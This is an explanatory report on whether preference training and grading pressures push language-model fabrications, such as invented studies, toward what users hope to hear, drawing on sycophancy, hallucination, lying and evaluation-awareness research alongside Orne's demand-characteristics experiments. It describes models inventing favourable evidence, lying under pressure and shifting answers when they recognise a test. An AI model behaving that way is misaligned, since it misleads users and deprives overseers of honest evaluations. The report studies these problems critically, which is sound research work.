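# Do helpfulness pressures shape AI fabrications toward what the user seems to want?

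## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it a small piece at a time. They sometimes produce references, figures, quotations or proof steps that look real but aren't, which researchers usually call *hallucination*. A mostly separate body of research studies *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or validating users when they should be corrected. This report connects the two by asking whether, when an assistant makes something up, the pressure on it to be helpful shifts the content toward what the user seems to want. People do something similar in experiments, where they pick up cues about the result the experimenter expects (psychologists call these cues *demand characteristics*) and adjust their answers to match.

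For example, a user asks an assistant for three studies showing that Valdorin, an imaginary supplement that nobody has tested, improves sleep. The assistant invents three studies, each with authors, a journal, a year and a result. In one, people on Valdorin fall asleep fourteen minutes sooner than people on a placebo.

The list has *topical fit* with the request because the studies are about Valdorin and sleep. It has *completion fit* because it supplies the three studies requested, although the true answer was that there are none. It has *directional fit* because all three studies found that Valdorin works, when an invented trial could as easily have found no effect. Now suppose the user once mentioned that she works nights and distrusts drug companies, and the assistant's memory feature saved the remark. If the invented trials enrolled night-shift nurses and took no industry money, they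 would also have *personal fit*, because they would match the stored information about her.

Only directional and personal fit resemble telling people what they want to hear, because only they change with the asker's wishes or identity. A competitor who hopes Valdorin fails would also get studies about Valdorin, and as many as he asked for. Someone who asks for three studies does want three, and training that rewards full answers may well produce more fabricated ones. But this completion fit serves every asker alike, so finding it is not evidence of tailoring.

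One test for directional fit is an *opposed-request test*, which asks the same question for users who want opposite conclusions and checks whether the fabrications change to match. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used this design on a related problem. It presented 60 disputes with the user on each side and in two orders, for 240 prompts, and kept the rest of the wording identical. A model judging only on content would favour the same position whichever side the user was on. The experiment measured which side the models took, not what they invented, but the same logic applies to invented evidence.

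The Valdorin request is a poor test in one respect, because it states the conclusion outright. An assistant that merely followed the instruction literally would also invent positive studies. A request that only hints at the conclusion is a better test, such as one where the user asks about the research on Valdorin and mentions sleeping much better since starting it.

### Fabrications, errors and lies

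A *fabrication* is specific content that a model presents as real or found but that has no basis in its sources or in fact, such as an invented reference, figure, proof step or result. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations for training detection models, separates contradicting an established fact from introducing an entity with no real-world basis. An assistant that gives a real trial the wrong year has made an honest recall error, while one that cites a trial nobody ran has fabricated. Fiction doesn't count, because a user who asks for a short story set in a sleep laboratory expects invented research. Some cases fall between error and fabrication, such as a citation that attributes a nonexistent article to a real researcher and a real journal.

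*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Ren and colleagues count a model as believing an answer only if it answers consistently when asked neutrally three times, with no incentive to mislead. Otherwise, they don't score its output under pressure as a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise uses "lie" only for questions whose true answer the model knows.

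By this standard, the Valdorin list may or may not be a lie, depending on how the same assistant answers when asked neutrally if anyone has tested Valdorin. If it reliably answers no, the list contradicts its belief. If it reliably answers yes, it is mistaken. If its answers vary, it had no belief for the list to contradict. The list reads the same in all three cases, so nobody can use the fabricated text alone to tell a lie from a guess.

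Much fabrication may be neither. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) borrow Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth and try to measure that indifference. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions track its own estimates (or systematically reverse them, which would be lying) and near 1 when the two are almost uncorrelated.

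One of their experiments also shows how to count fabrications by direction. A shopping assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, but the product data don't specify whether it has that feature. Claiming that it does is a fabrication in the wanted direction, while claiming that it doesn't is an equally baseless but unwelcome one. Answering that the data don't specify is *abstention*, a term that covers declining to answer or stating that something is unknown or doesn't exist. Before the researchers applied their own preference training, the model Llama-3-8b abstained in 62.3% of these cases, claimed the feature in 20.9% and denied it in 16.8%. It therefore fabricated in more than a third of cases, only slightly more often in the direction the customer wanted.

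### What sycophancy research measures

Most sycophancy research concerns agreement. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model answers 5, although it would otherwise have answered 6. The user had already supplied the wrong answer, and the model only endorsed it. In the Valdorin case, by contrast, the assistant itself supplied evidence to support the user's hope.

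Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they study into a grid of eight cells. The largest cell, with 44 papers, covers explicit agreement with a user's error on a checkable matter. No cell is for invented content. The closest, with 16 papers, covers responses that favour the user's leaning through framing, omission or selective evidence. Another 11 papers deal with models that carry on without correcting a flawed premise, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls false-premise adoption. The Valdorin request contains such a premise, because it assumes that the studies exist. But knowing that a model left the premise uncorrected doesn't tell us what it then invented or whom the invention favoured.

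The measuring tools have the same gap. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five approaches: describing the user's identity, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing images with contradictory text, and having a second model grade the answers. They warn that identity prompts can make personalization look like sycophancy. This applies directly to personal fit, because an assistant that points a night worker to a real study of night workers is doing its job. Even *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of training, relies on benchmarks that test for changed factual answers, mirrored opinions and protection of the user's self-image.

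Some recent definitions of sycophancy are broad enough to include fabrication. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires (1) a user cue, which may be implicit, (2) a response that shifts toward the cue, and (3) a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", such as weaker factual grounding. A fabricated study meets all three conditions if the AI invented it to suit the user's hope, but it fails the second if it would have come out the same for any user.

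Fabrications that favour the user's apparent view have also been observed directly in a few cases. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that gave the answer a biased prompt had favoured. On objective tasks, the models occasionally fabricated information or made plain mathematical mistakes that supported that answer. More often, their reasoning supported a different answer or none, and they abruptly switched to the favoured one in the conclusion. Evidence can also favour the user's view without any fabrication. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the true process behind the data. It found that an unmodified chatbot behaved no differently from one explicitly instructed to confirm the user's hypothesis. The paper treats this as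 a separate risk from hallucination, since a one-sided sample misleads even when every item in it is true.

### How developers train an assistant, and where the pressure enters

Training starts with a *base model*, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. This stage does not train the model to satisfy anyone. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In *preference training*, developers train it to give responses that people, or models used in their place, rate higher.

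OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an early and influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked alternative responses, four to nine at a time. A second model, the reward model, learned from those rankings to score responses by how much a contractor would like them. The developers then had the language model answer more prompts and adjusted it to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a fixed reference model (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*).

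Newer recipes add a further stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) train a base model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check (of a mathematical answer, for example) can supply the reward. They also released the *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can give the model the same request before and after preference training.

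"Helpfulness pressure" can refer to several parts of this process, most obviously raters' preferences. A rater who can't easily check whether a trial exists may well prefer the answer that lists three. The InstructGPT paper states, "During training we prioritize helpfulness to the user," though in the final evaluations the researchers asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ordinary users can add to the pressure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. Among the update's several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. The company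 also saw memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, which bears on personal fit, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The example answers used in SFT may push a model the same way before anyone ranks its answers. If nearly every example supplies exactly what the instruction asked for, the model can learn to answer requests for three things with three things. Grading rules are another source of pressure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests penalize admissions of uncertainty, so guessing improves scores. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Some of the pressure may also come from the prompt, without any change to the model, as when a user asks for "three" or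 a company's standing instruction calls for complete answers.

In the strict sense, preference training means training on raters' preferences only, so a fabrication that suits the user isn't necessarily a result of it. Of the 106 researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. But the survey measured opinion, and 47 of the respondents had written papers in the review. It also covered sycophancy as a whole, which in this literature mostly means agreement.

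### The rival answer

A simpler account doesn't involve pleasing the user. The model lacks the information, so it guesses, and the guess is on topic because the model predicts text from what came before. Krishnamurthy describes the user's prompt as the opening segment of a sequence, with no special status once generation starts, and each new token as drawn from probabilities the model computes from the preceding text. After a request for three studies showing that Valdorin improves sleep, a list of three such studies is a very likely continuation, because such lists tend to follow such requests.

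Theory supports the guessing part by explaining fabrication without reference to raters, rewards or what a user hopes to hear. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives lower bounds on how often a model that predicts text well should invent things, even under ideal conditions. References to nonexistent articles are among its motivating examples. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors in base models to statistical pressure, because when a model can't distinguish false statements from facts, it will produce some false ones.

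This account explains topical fit completely and much of completion fit. It also explains directional fit when the request names the conclusion. It can even explain personal fit, since a remark about night shifts earlier in the conversation makes the model more likely to write about night-shift nurses. A base model could show fit in all these ways. But on its own, the account gives no reason to expect the same model, given the same prompt, to lean further toward the user's wishes after preference training.

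## How research subjects bend their answers toward what they think is wanted

Psychologists have long had trouble separating how people respond to a task from how they respond to what someone wants. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, the hypnosis researcher Martin Orne (1962) argued that people in experiments try to work out what the experiment is for, then tend to behave in whatever way would make it succeed. He introduced the term demand characteristics for the cues they use, which include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne remarked that if students take the same test twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest of them knows that the experimenter expects a change.

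### Orne's demonstrations

Orne wanted to know whether hypnosis gives an experimenter more control over people than ordinary instructions do, so he needed a task that waking subjects would refuse or soon abandon. In one pilot study, each subject got about 2,000 sheets of random digits and was told to add every adjacent pair, which took 224 sums a sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. Five and a half hours later, the subject was still working and the experimenter gave up. A second version made the work openly pointless. After each sheet, the subject picked up a card, and every card said to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. People still kept going for several hours, and afterwards they explained that it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

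Orne called this work "highly informal", and each group had three or four people. It also isn't evidence that subjects try to confirm a hypothesis, because they were only following the experimenter's instructions. The sums resemble completion fit in the Valdorin request, because the subjects produced the additions they were asked for.

Orne also claimed that subjects care how the study turns out, which resembles directional fit. As part of his evidence, he noted that subjects often asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" He also cited his own earlier study, in which the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But Orne recognized that subjects might work out a hypothesis by noticing their own behaviour, in which case the guess would be a result of the effect, not its cause.

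A better test changes the cues but keeps the treatment the same. Orne and Karl Scheibe ran one in 1964 on sensory deprivation. In a series of studies, people cut off from sights and sounds had reported hallucinations. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) noted that the dramatic effects in those studies tended to start about two-thirds of the way through, whether the session lasted eight hours or three weeks. The timing of a physical effect of isolation shouldn't depend on the planned length of the session, but the timing of an effect caused by people's expectations of what should happen before the end could.

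Ten subjects therefore went through the procedures of a sensory deprivation study without any deprivation. The researchers screened them for physical and emotional disorders, had them sign a release form, and kept a tray of syringes and emergency drugs at hand. They then locked each subject for four hours in a well-lit cubicle with a comfortable chair, food, water and some optional sums. The subject could press a red "panic button" for immediate release and use a microphone to report seeing, hearing or smelling anything strange. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same conditions but had no medical screening, release form or button. The researchers told them they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment.

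Both groups took tests from earlier deprivation research before and after. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the predicted direction, six of them significantly at the 10% level. A combined test on all the measures gave a one-tailed p of 0.001. In *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, Orne (1966) later described the group differences as significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 14 measures at a 10% threshold, so six is well above that, though the measures aren't independent because they came from the same 20 people.

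The control group was also cued, since a subject who learns he is a control has reason to expect that little will happen to him. The study therefore measured the difference between groups with opposite expectations, much as an opposed-request test does. Orne concluded that the trappings of such studies could produce many of the reported effects on their own, but not that sensory deprivation has no real effects.

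Expectations can also affect responses that people don't deliberately control. In a 1965 experiment, Gustafson and Orne told one group that lie detectors fail on psychopaths and habitual liars, which gave these subjects a reason to hope the machine would catch them. They told another group that only very intelligent and emotionally stable people can beat it, which gave those subjects a reason to hope it would miss. Each subject concealed a number while the machine recorded the skin's electrical response. The experimenter then named either the right number or a wrong one, chosen at random, as though the machine had caught or missed the lie. Subjects who got the result they had hoped for reacted less on the next round and became harder to detect, so the same feedback had opposite effects in the two groups.

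### Finding out what subjects inferred

Orne proposed several ways to discover what a study had led its subjects to expect. The simplest is to ask them afterwards, starting with an open question about what they think the experiment was for and encouraging a guess if they answer "I don't know". Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which the subject suspects that knowing too much will disqualify him and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so neither probes very far. It helps if the interviewer hasn't seen how the subject behaved.

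A second method leaves out the treatment. The researcher shows people the room and equipment, explains the procedure, and asks them to respond as if they had been through it. Orne's group did this for sensory deprivation before the panic-button study, and people who had only imagined the isolation produced data remarkably like those from real studies.

The third method uses simulators. In the hypnosis work, these were people who couldn't be hypnotized and were asked to fake it for a second experimenter, who didn't know which subjects were faking. They got no special training, so they had to rely on the cues available to every subject. They deceived even experienced hypnotists.

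Orne called these methods "quasi-controls" because they can't show what caused the real subjects' behaviour. If simulators behave exactly like hypnotized people, the cues were enough to reveal what the experimenter expected, but hypnosis may still have had an effect. In Orne's example, people who are only told that they would be taking three sleeping capsules can convincingly act drowsy on a concentration test, but the real capsules still put people to sleep. Questioning people afterwards has a similar flaw. Someone who fell asleep after a large dose will correctly say that it was a sleeping pill, but that belief didn't make him sleep.

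### How large the effect is

For decades after Orne, researchers worried about demand characteristics more than they measured them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured them by creating them on purpose. They assume that a participant chooses an action *a*, such as how much money to give away, to maximize

U(a) = v(a) + φ · a · E[h]

Here v(a) is the value the participant gets from the action itself. The term h is +1 if the experimenter wants more of the action and −1 if the experimenter wants less, and E[h] is the value of h the participant expects on average. The weight φ measures how much the participant cares about pleasing the experimenter. The second term, which distorts the result, disappears if φ is zero (the participant doesn't care) or if E[h] is zero (the participant has no idea which the experimenter wants).

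De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran 11 standard economics tasks with about 19,000 people online, telling some participants that they expected more of an action and others that they expected less. If these open statements are at least as informative as any hints in the ordinary design, undistorted behaviour should lie between the two groups' averages. With a weak cue, the researchers told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and in most tasks wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. With a strong cue, they told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, and the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

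In another experiment, each participant chose first without a cue and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, about 30% didn't change, and about 5% moved the opposite way. In a task where participants pressed keys for pay, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much to them as a 20% rise in the pay rate.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random share of them what the researchers hoped to find. One design tested whether people prefer news from outlets that favour their own party. Some respondents read that the researchers expected this, and others read that the researchers expected a preference for critical outlets, each with a plausible reason. Neither version changed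 the result. In another set of surveys, some respondents could also earn a 25-cent bonus for answering in line with the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes shifted the results, but Mummolo and Peterson found no detectable change across all the experiments combined.

The two findings differ partly because the teams measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues measured how far a cue moves people's behaviour, whereas Mummolo and Peterson measured whether it changes the difference between treated and untreated groups. A cue that moves both groups equally leaves that difference unchanged. To help confirm a hypothesis about the difference, a respondent would also have to work out which group she was in and what the other group was seeing. An opposed-request test on a language model is closer to the first measurement, because it measures whether the output moves with the user's wish. A null result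 like Mummolo and Peterson's is therefore weaker evidence against directional fit than it may seem.

Many of their respondents also missed the cue, even though they had read it only a few minutes earlier. Without any hint, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raises the possibility that the null result reflects little more than this inattention.

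Inattention can't explain every null result. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 2,254 people, published as *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Participants who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing (E[h] in the equation), but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes, which suggests that φ was close to zero. One of the tasks was the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. That game was among the most responsive to weak cues in de Quidt and colleagues' data, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The wording may matter, since learning a study's hypothesis is less direct than hearing that the researchers expect you to give more.

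Nicholas Coles and colleagues made the broadest estimate by pooling 252 results from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. Telling participants the hypothesis moved their responses toward it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). But the results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, to 0.89 (the prediction interval).

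Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose "effectively but not obviously", because subjects who fully realize what the experimenter wants "lean over backwards to be honest". But De Quidt and colleagues found that the blunt cue had more than four times the effect of the mild one. However, the blunt cue, "you will do us a favor", is a request as well as a clue, and someone determined to report honestly can still grant a request to give away more money.

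Economists who have studied whether these effects threaten their findings are fairly unconcerned. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested what an "ill-intentioned" researcher could achieve by applying strong cues in opposite directions to the two conditions of an experiment. Across a laboratory and two online subject pools, the cues couldn't erase or reverse any of four classic effects, but in the larger online samples they could make a difference appear where none existed. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that these effects probably have a limited impact and that good design usually deals with them. Their conclusion concerns experiments in which people make real choices or report real attitudes, so it applies less to someone who has no answer to give.

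### Invented opinions and invented memories

For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

This is close to completion fit. People were asked for an opinion and gave one, although they had little reason to think the interviewer preferred one answer to the other. Some may have been bluffing to avoid looking ignorant. Others may have guessed from the name what such a law would do and answered from their general feelings about government. The second group resembles a model that fills a gap with something plausible, which doesn't require guessing what anyone wants. The drop after the extra question also shows how much of the invention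 depended on how easy it was to say "I don't know".

In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed participants a film clip and then made them answer every question about it, including questions about things that hadn't happened. For example, the interviewer asked where a character was bleeding after a fall, although the film showed no bleeding, and wouldn't accept "I don't know." Participants eventually gave an answer, such as the knee. The interviewer confirmed some of these invented answers as correct and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember the confirmed inventions as things they had seen, and more confident about them, than the others. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed inventions unprompted.

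The experiment separates two kinds of pressure. The demand for an answer led the witness to invent one. The interviewer's approval came afterwards, so it can't have shaped the invention, but it did affect what the witness later believed and repeated. Preference training is roughly similar, since approval also follows the answer and changes later behaviour. However, the interviewer approved whatever the witness said, whether it was a knee or an elbow, while raters who consistently preferred one kind of invention could teach a model to favour that kind.

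Neither study tested whether people's made-up answers lean toward what the asker wants. A human version of the full Valdorin case would need people who have no answer, an asker who visibly hopes for a particular one, and a comparison group whose asker hopes for the opposite.

### What carries over to language models

In the human studies, a cue leads the subject to infer what is wanted, and that inference shapes the response. Models clearly receive cues too, and those cues are easier to control. A human subject picks up cues from campus gossip and the look of the laboratory, but a model with no outside tools has only its training and the text or images it is given. A researcher can therefore change one sentence about the user's hopes and hold everything else fixed.

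There is also some evidence for inference. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of test material and ordinary use. The best models told the two apart well above chance, though less well than people did. They could also often identify what a test was testing for, both from a list of options and in their own words. This is essentially Orne's questioning of subjects, and it has the same limit, since a model that can name a test's purpose when asked hasn't necessarily used that knowledge while taking the test.

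In an early test, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave personality questionnaires to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They varied how many questions a model saw at once, on the theory that more questions would make a personality test easier to recognize. When the models saw more questions, they described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations. Reversing the wording of the items weakened the shift but didn't remove it, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't fully explain it.

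Those models are long out of date, and the finding concerns *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish this from demand effects because the flattering answer may not be the one the researcher hopes for. A model that presents itself as conscientious to everyone isn't adapting to the person asking. A test closer to Orne's work would tell a model which conclusion is wanted, as when a user tells a data-analysis agent what result to expect, and check whether its findings shift toward that conclusion.

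De Quidt and colleagues' equation is still useful here if φ stands for the weight that the wanted answer has on the output, which doesn't imply that the model cares about anyone. Preference training could raise that weight. It could also make the model better at inferring what the user hopes for, which would increase the size of E[h] and produce more directional fit even if φ stayed the same. Asking each checkpoint what the user hopes to hear would help distinguish the two effects, although a base model may not answer reliably.

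Orne's explanation of why subjects comply doesn't apply to AI models. His volunteers wanted to contribute to science and feel their afternoon had been useful. Preference training involves no such wish, and whether it favours fabrications that users would welcome depends on what the raters preferred. For the same reason, the human effect sizes can't be used as estimates for models. A cue that shifts people's behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations in an economic game might have no effect on a model, or a large one.

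Orne thought that subjects respond to demand characteristics mostly without noticing, so the comparison doesn't require a model to know that it is accommodating anyone. His remark about overly obvious cues suggests testing whether a model trained to push back on blatant pressure would resist a user who insists that Valdorin works but still accommodate one who only mentions sleeping better.

For experiments, the most useful difference between people and models is memory. People remember taking part in one version of an experiment, and de Quidt and colleagues acknowledged that participants who had already made one choice might want their second to look consistent. A model without a memory feature starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The same model can therefore answer hundreds of times for a user who hopes Valdorin works and hundreds of times for one who hopes it fails,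 without its earlier answers influencing later ones.

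## Three reasons an invented answer would fit the request, and how to tell them apart

An assistant that invents three favourable studies of Valdorin could be doing so for at least three reasons. The request may make favourable studies the most likely text to come next (*conditioning*). Training and testing may have rewarded the model for answering when it didn't know (*rewarded guessing*). Or raters may have preferred welcome answers to unwelcome ones, and preference training taught the model to give them (*preference reward*). All three can operate in one model, and a single invented study looks the same whichever caused it. But different conditions should change the fabrications depending on the cause.

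### Conditioning

A language model gives a whole answer a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The prompt appears in every factor, so it affects the authors' names, the journal and the result. The text the model has already written also affects what comes next. After the words "Three randomized trials support the use of Valdorin", a trial that found no effect would be an odd continuation, so the model is unlikely to produce one.

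A request that assumes Valdorin works is therefore likely to produce favourable invented studies, even from a model that nobody has trained to please users. The model may also have a bias that doesn't depend on the request. If most supplement trials in its training text report a benefit, the trials it invents will probably report one too, whether the user believes in Valdorin or doubts it.

Base models respond to opinions in the prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families. Each question appeared once on its own and once with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model deferred to these claims to some degree, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The experiment shows that learning to predict text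 is enough to produce this deference, but not how far it extends to invented studies, because the models were choosing among listed options.

Yao and colleagues also separated how far a claim shifts a model's probabilities from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 20%, and the remark "I think the answer is B" changes these to 45% and 30%. The ratio of A to B falls from 3 to 1.5. They call the drop in the ratio's natural logarithm, here 0.69, the *push*. The model still answers A, so a study that counts only changed answers would record no effect. Two checkpoints can have the same push but change their answers at very different rates, because one favored its original answers more strongly.

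### Rewarded guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two steps, the first of which concerns base models. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and by their bound, a model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

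Invented references fit this argument less well. Authors publicize their papers, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, yet made-up references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this puzzle in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

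The second step concerns grading. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess beats "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right, p, is above zero. Penalties for errors change the sum. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). A grader who wants answers only above some confidence t can therefore set L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is then 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, evidently a slip.) At the 75% threshold, a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

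Few tests work this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so a grading rule could influence a model that is never given the rule.

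The proof assumes that some answer would earn the point, but no list of Valdorin studies can be right. A grader who knew this would give an invented list nothing and might give full marks to "there are none". The incentive to invent a list remains only if the grader can't check, or if a habit learned on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones. Both seem likely enough. Language models grade several of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

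Rewarding a model for correct answers gives it no reason to favour the answer the user wants. The best guess is the most probable answer, which should be the same for a believer and a sceptic unless their remarks are themselves evidence. For example, someone who has slept better since starting Valdorin has offered a little evidence that it works. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These fabrications have completion fit but no direction, because nobody was hoping for any of those dates.

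Training experiments support the link between rewards and guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Teaching one model to obey whatever threshold the user states is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the penalty derived above as a training reward and describes an earlier attempt that failed when it sampled thresholds across the full range.

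Stating the penalty in the prompt has only a partial effect. Kalai and colleagues tried it on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four averaged below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar collapse on hard questions, even when models were explicitly told to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer.

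In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, given no threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. By the formula above, that is the right cutoff for answering if an error loses about 0.63 points. Gemma was therefore more cautious than pure right-or-wrong grading would make it, but it still answered many questions it was more likely to get wrong than right. Together, these results look more like a trained habit of answering than a calculation of the odds for each question.

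### Preference reward

Preference training tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the standard solution to this problem:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The reference model, usually the SFT model, gives that answer with probability π_ref(y|x), and the ideally trained model gives it with probability π\*(y|x). The reward r(x,y) is the answer's score, and exp is the exponential function. β sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the reference model, so a small β gives the reward more influence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", because the results of the multiplication still need rescaling to add up to 1.

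Suppose a hopeful user asks about research on Valdorin. The SFT model invents supporting evidence 30% of the time, invents contradicting evidence 20% of the time, and abstains 50% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies each probability by exp(2r), where r is the reward, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. A reward of 1 multiplies a probability by 7.39, a reward of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.49, and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 1. If raters give both kinds of invention a reward of 1 and abstention a reward of 0, the products are 2.22, 1.48 and 0.50, which give the second row below after division. The third row assumes that raters like supporting evidence much better than contradicting evidence.

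| Rewards | Supports | Contradicts | Abstains | All fabrications | Supports ÷ contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Supports 1, contradicts 1, abstains 0 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Supports 1, contradicts 0.2, abstains 0 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 7.4 |

With equal rewards, supporting fabrications rise from 30% of answers to 53%, and contradicting ones grow in the same proportion, because the raters liked getting an answer and didn't mind which. Counting only the supporting fabrications would wrongly suggest that the model had become more inclined to flatter. With unequal rewards, the model fabricates slightly less overall, but a much larger share of its fabrications support the user. The amount of fabrication and its direction therefore need to be measured separately.

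Dividing the formula for one kind of answer by the formula for the other gives the general rule:

ratio after training = ratio before training × exp((r_supports − r_contradicts)/β)

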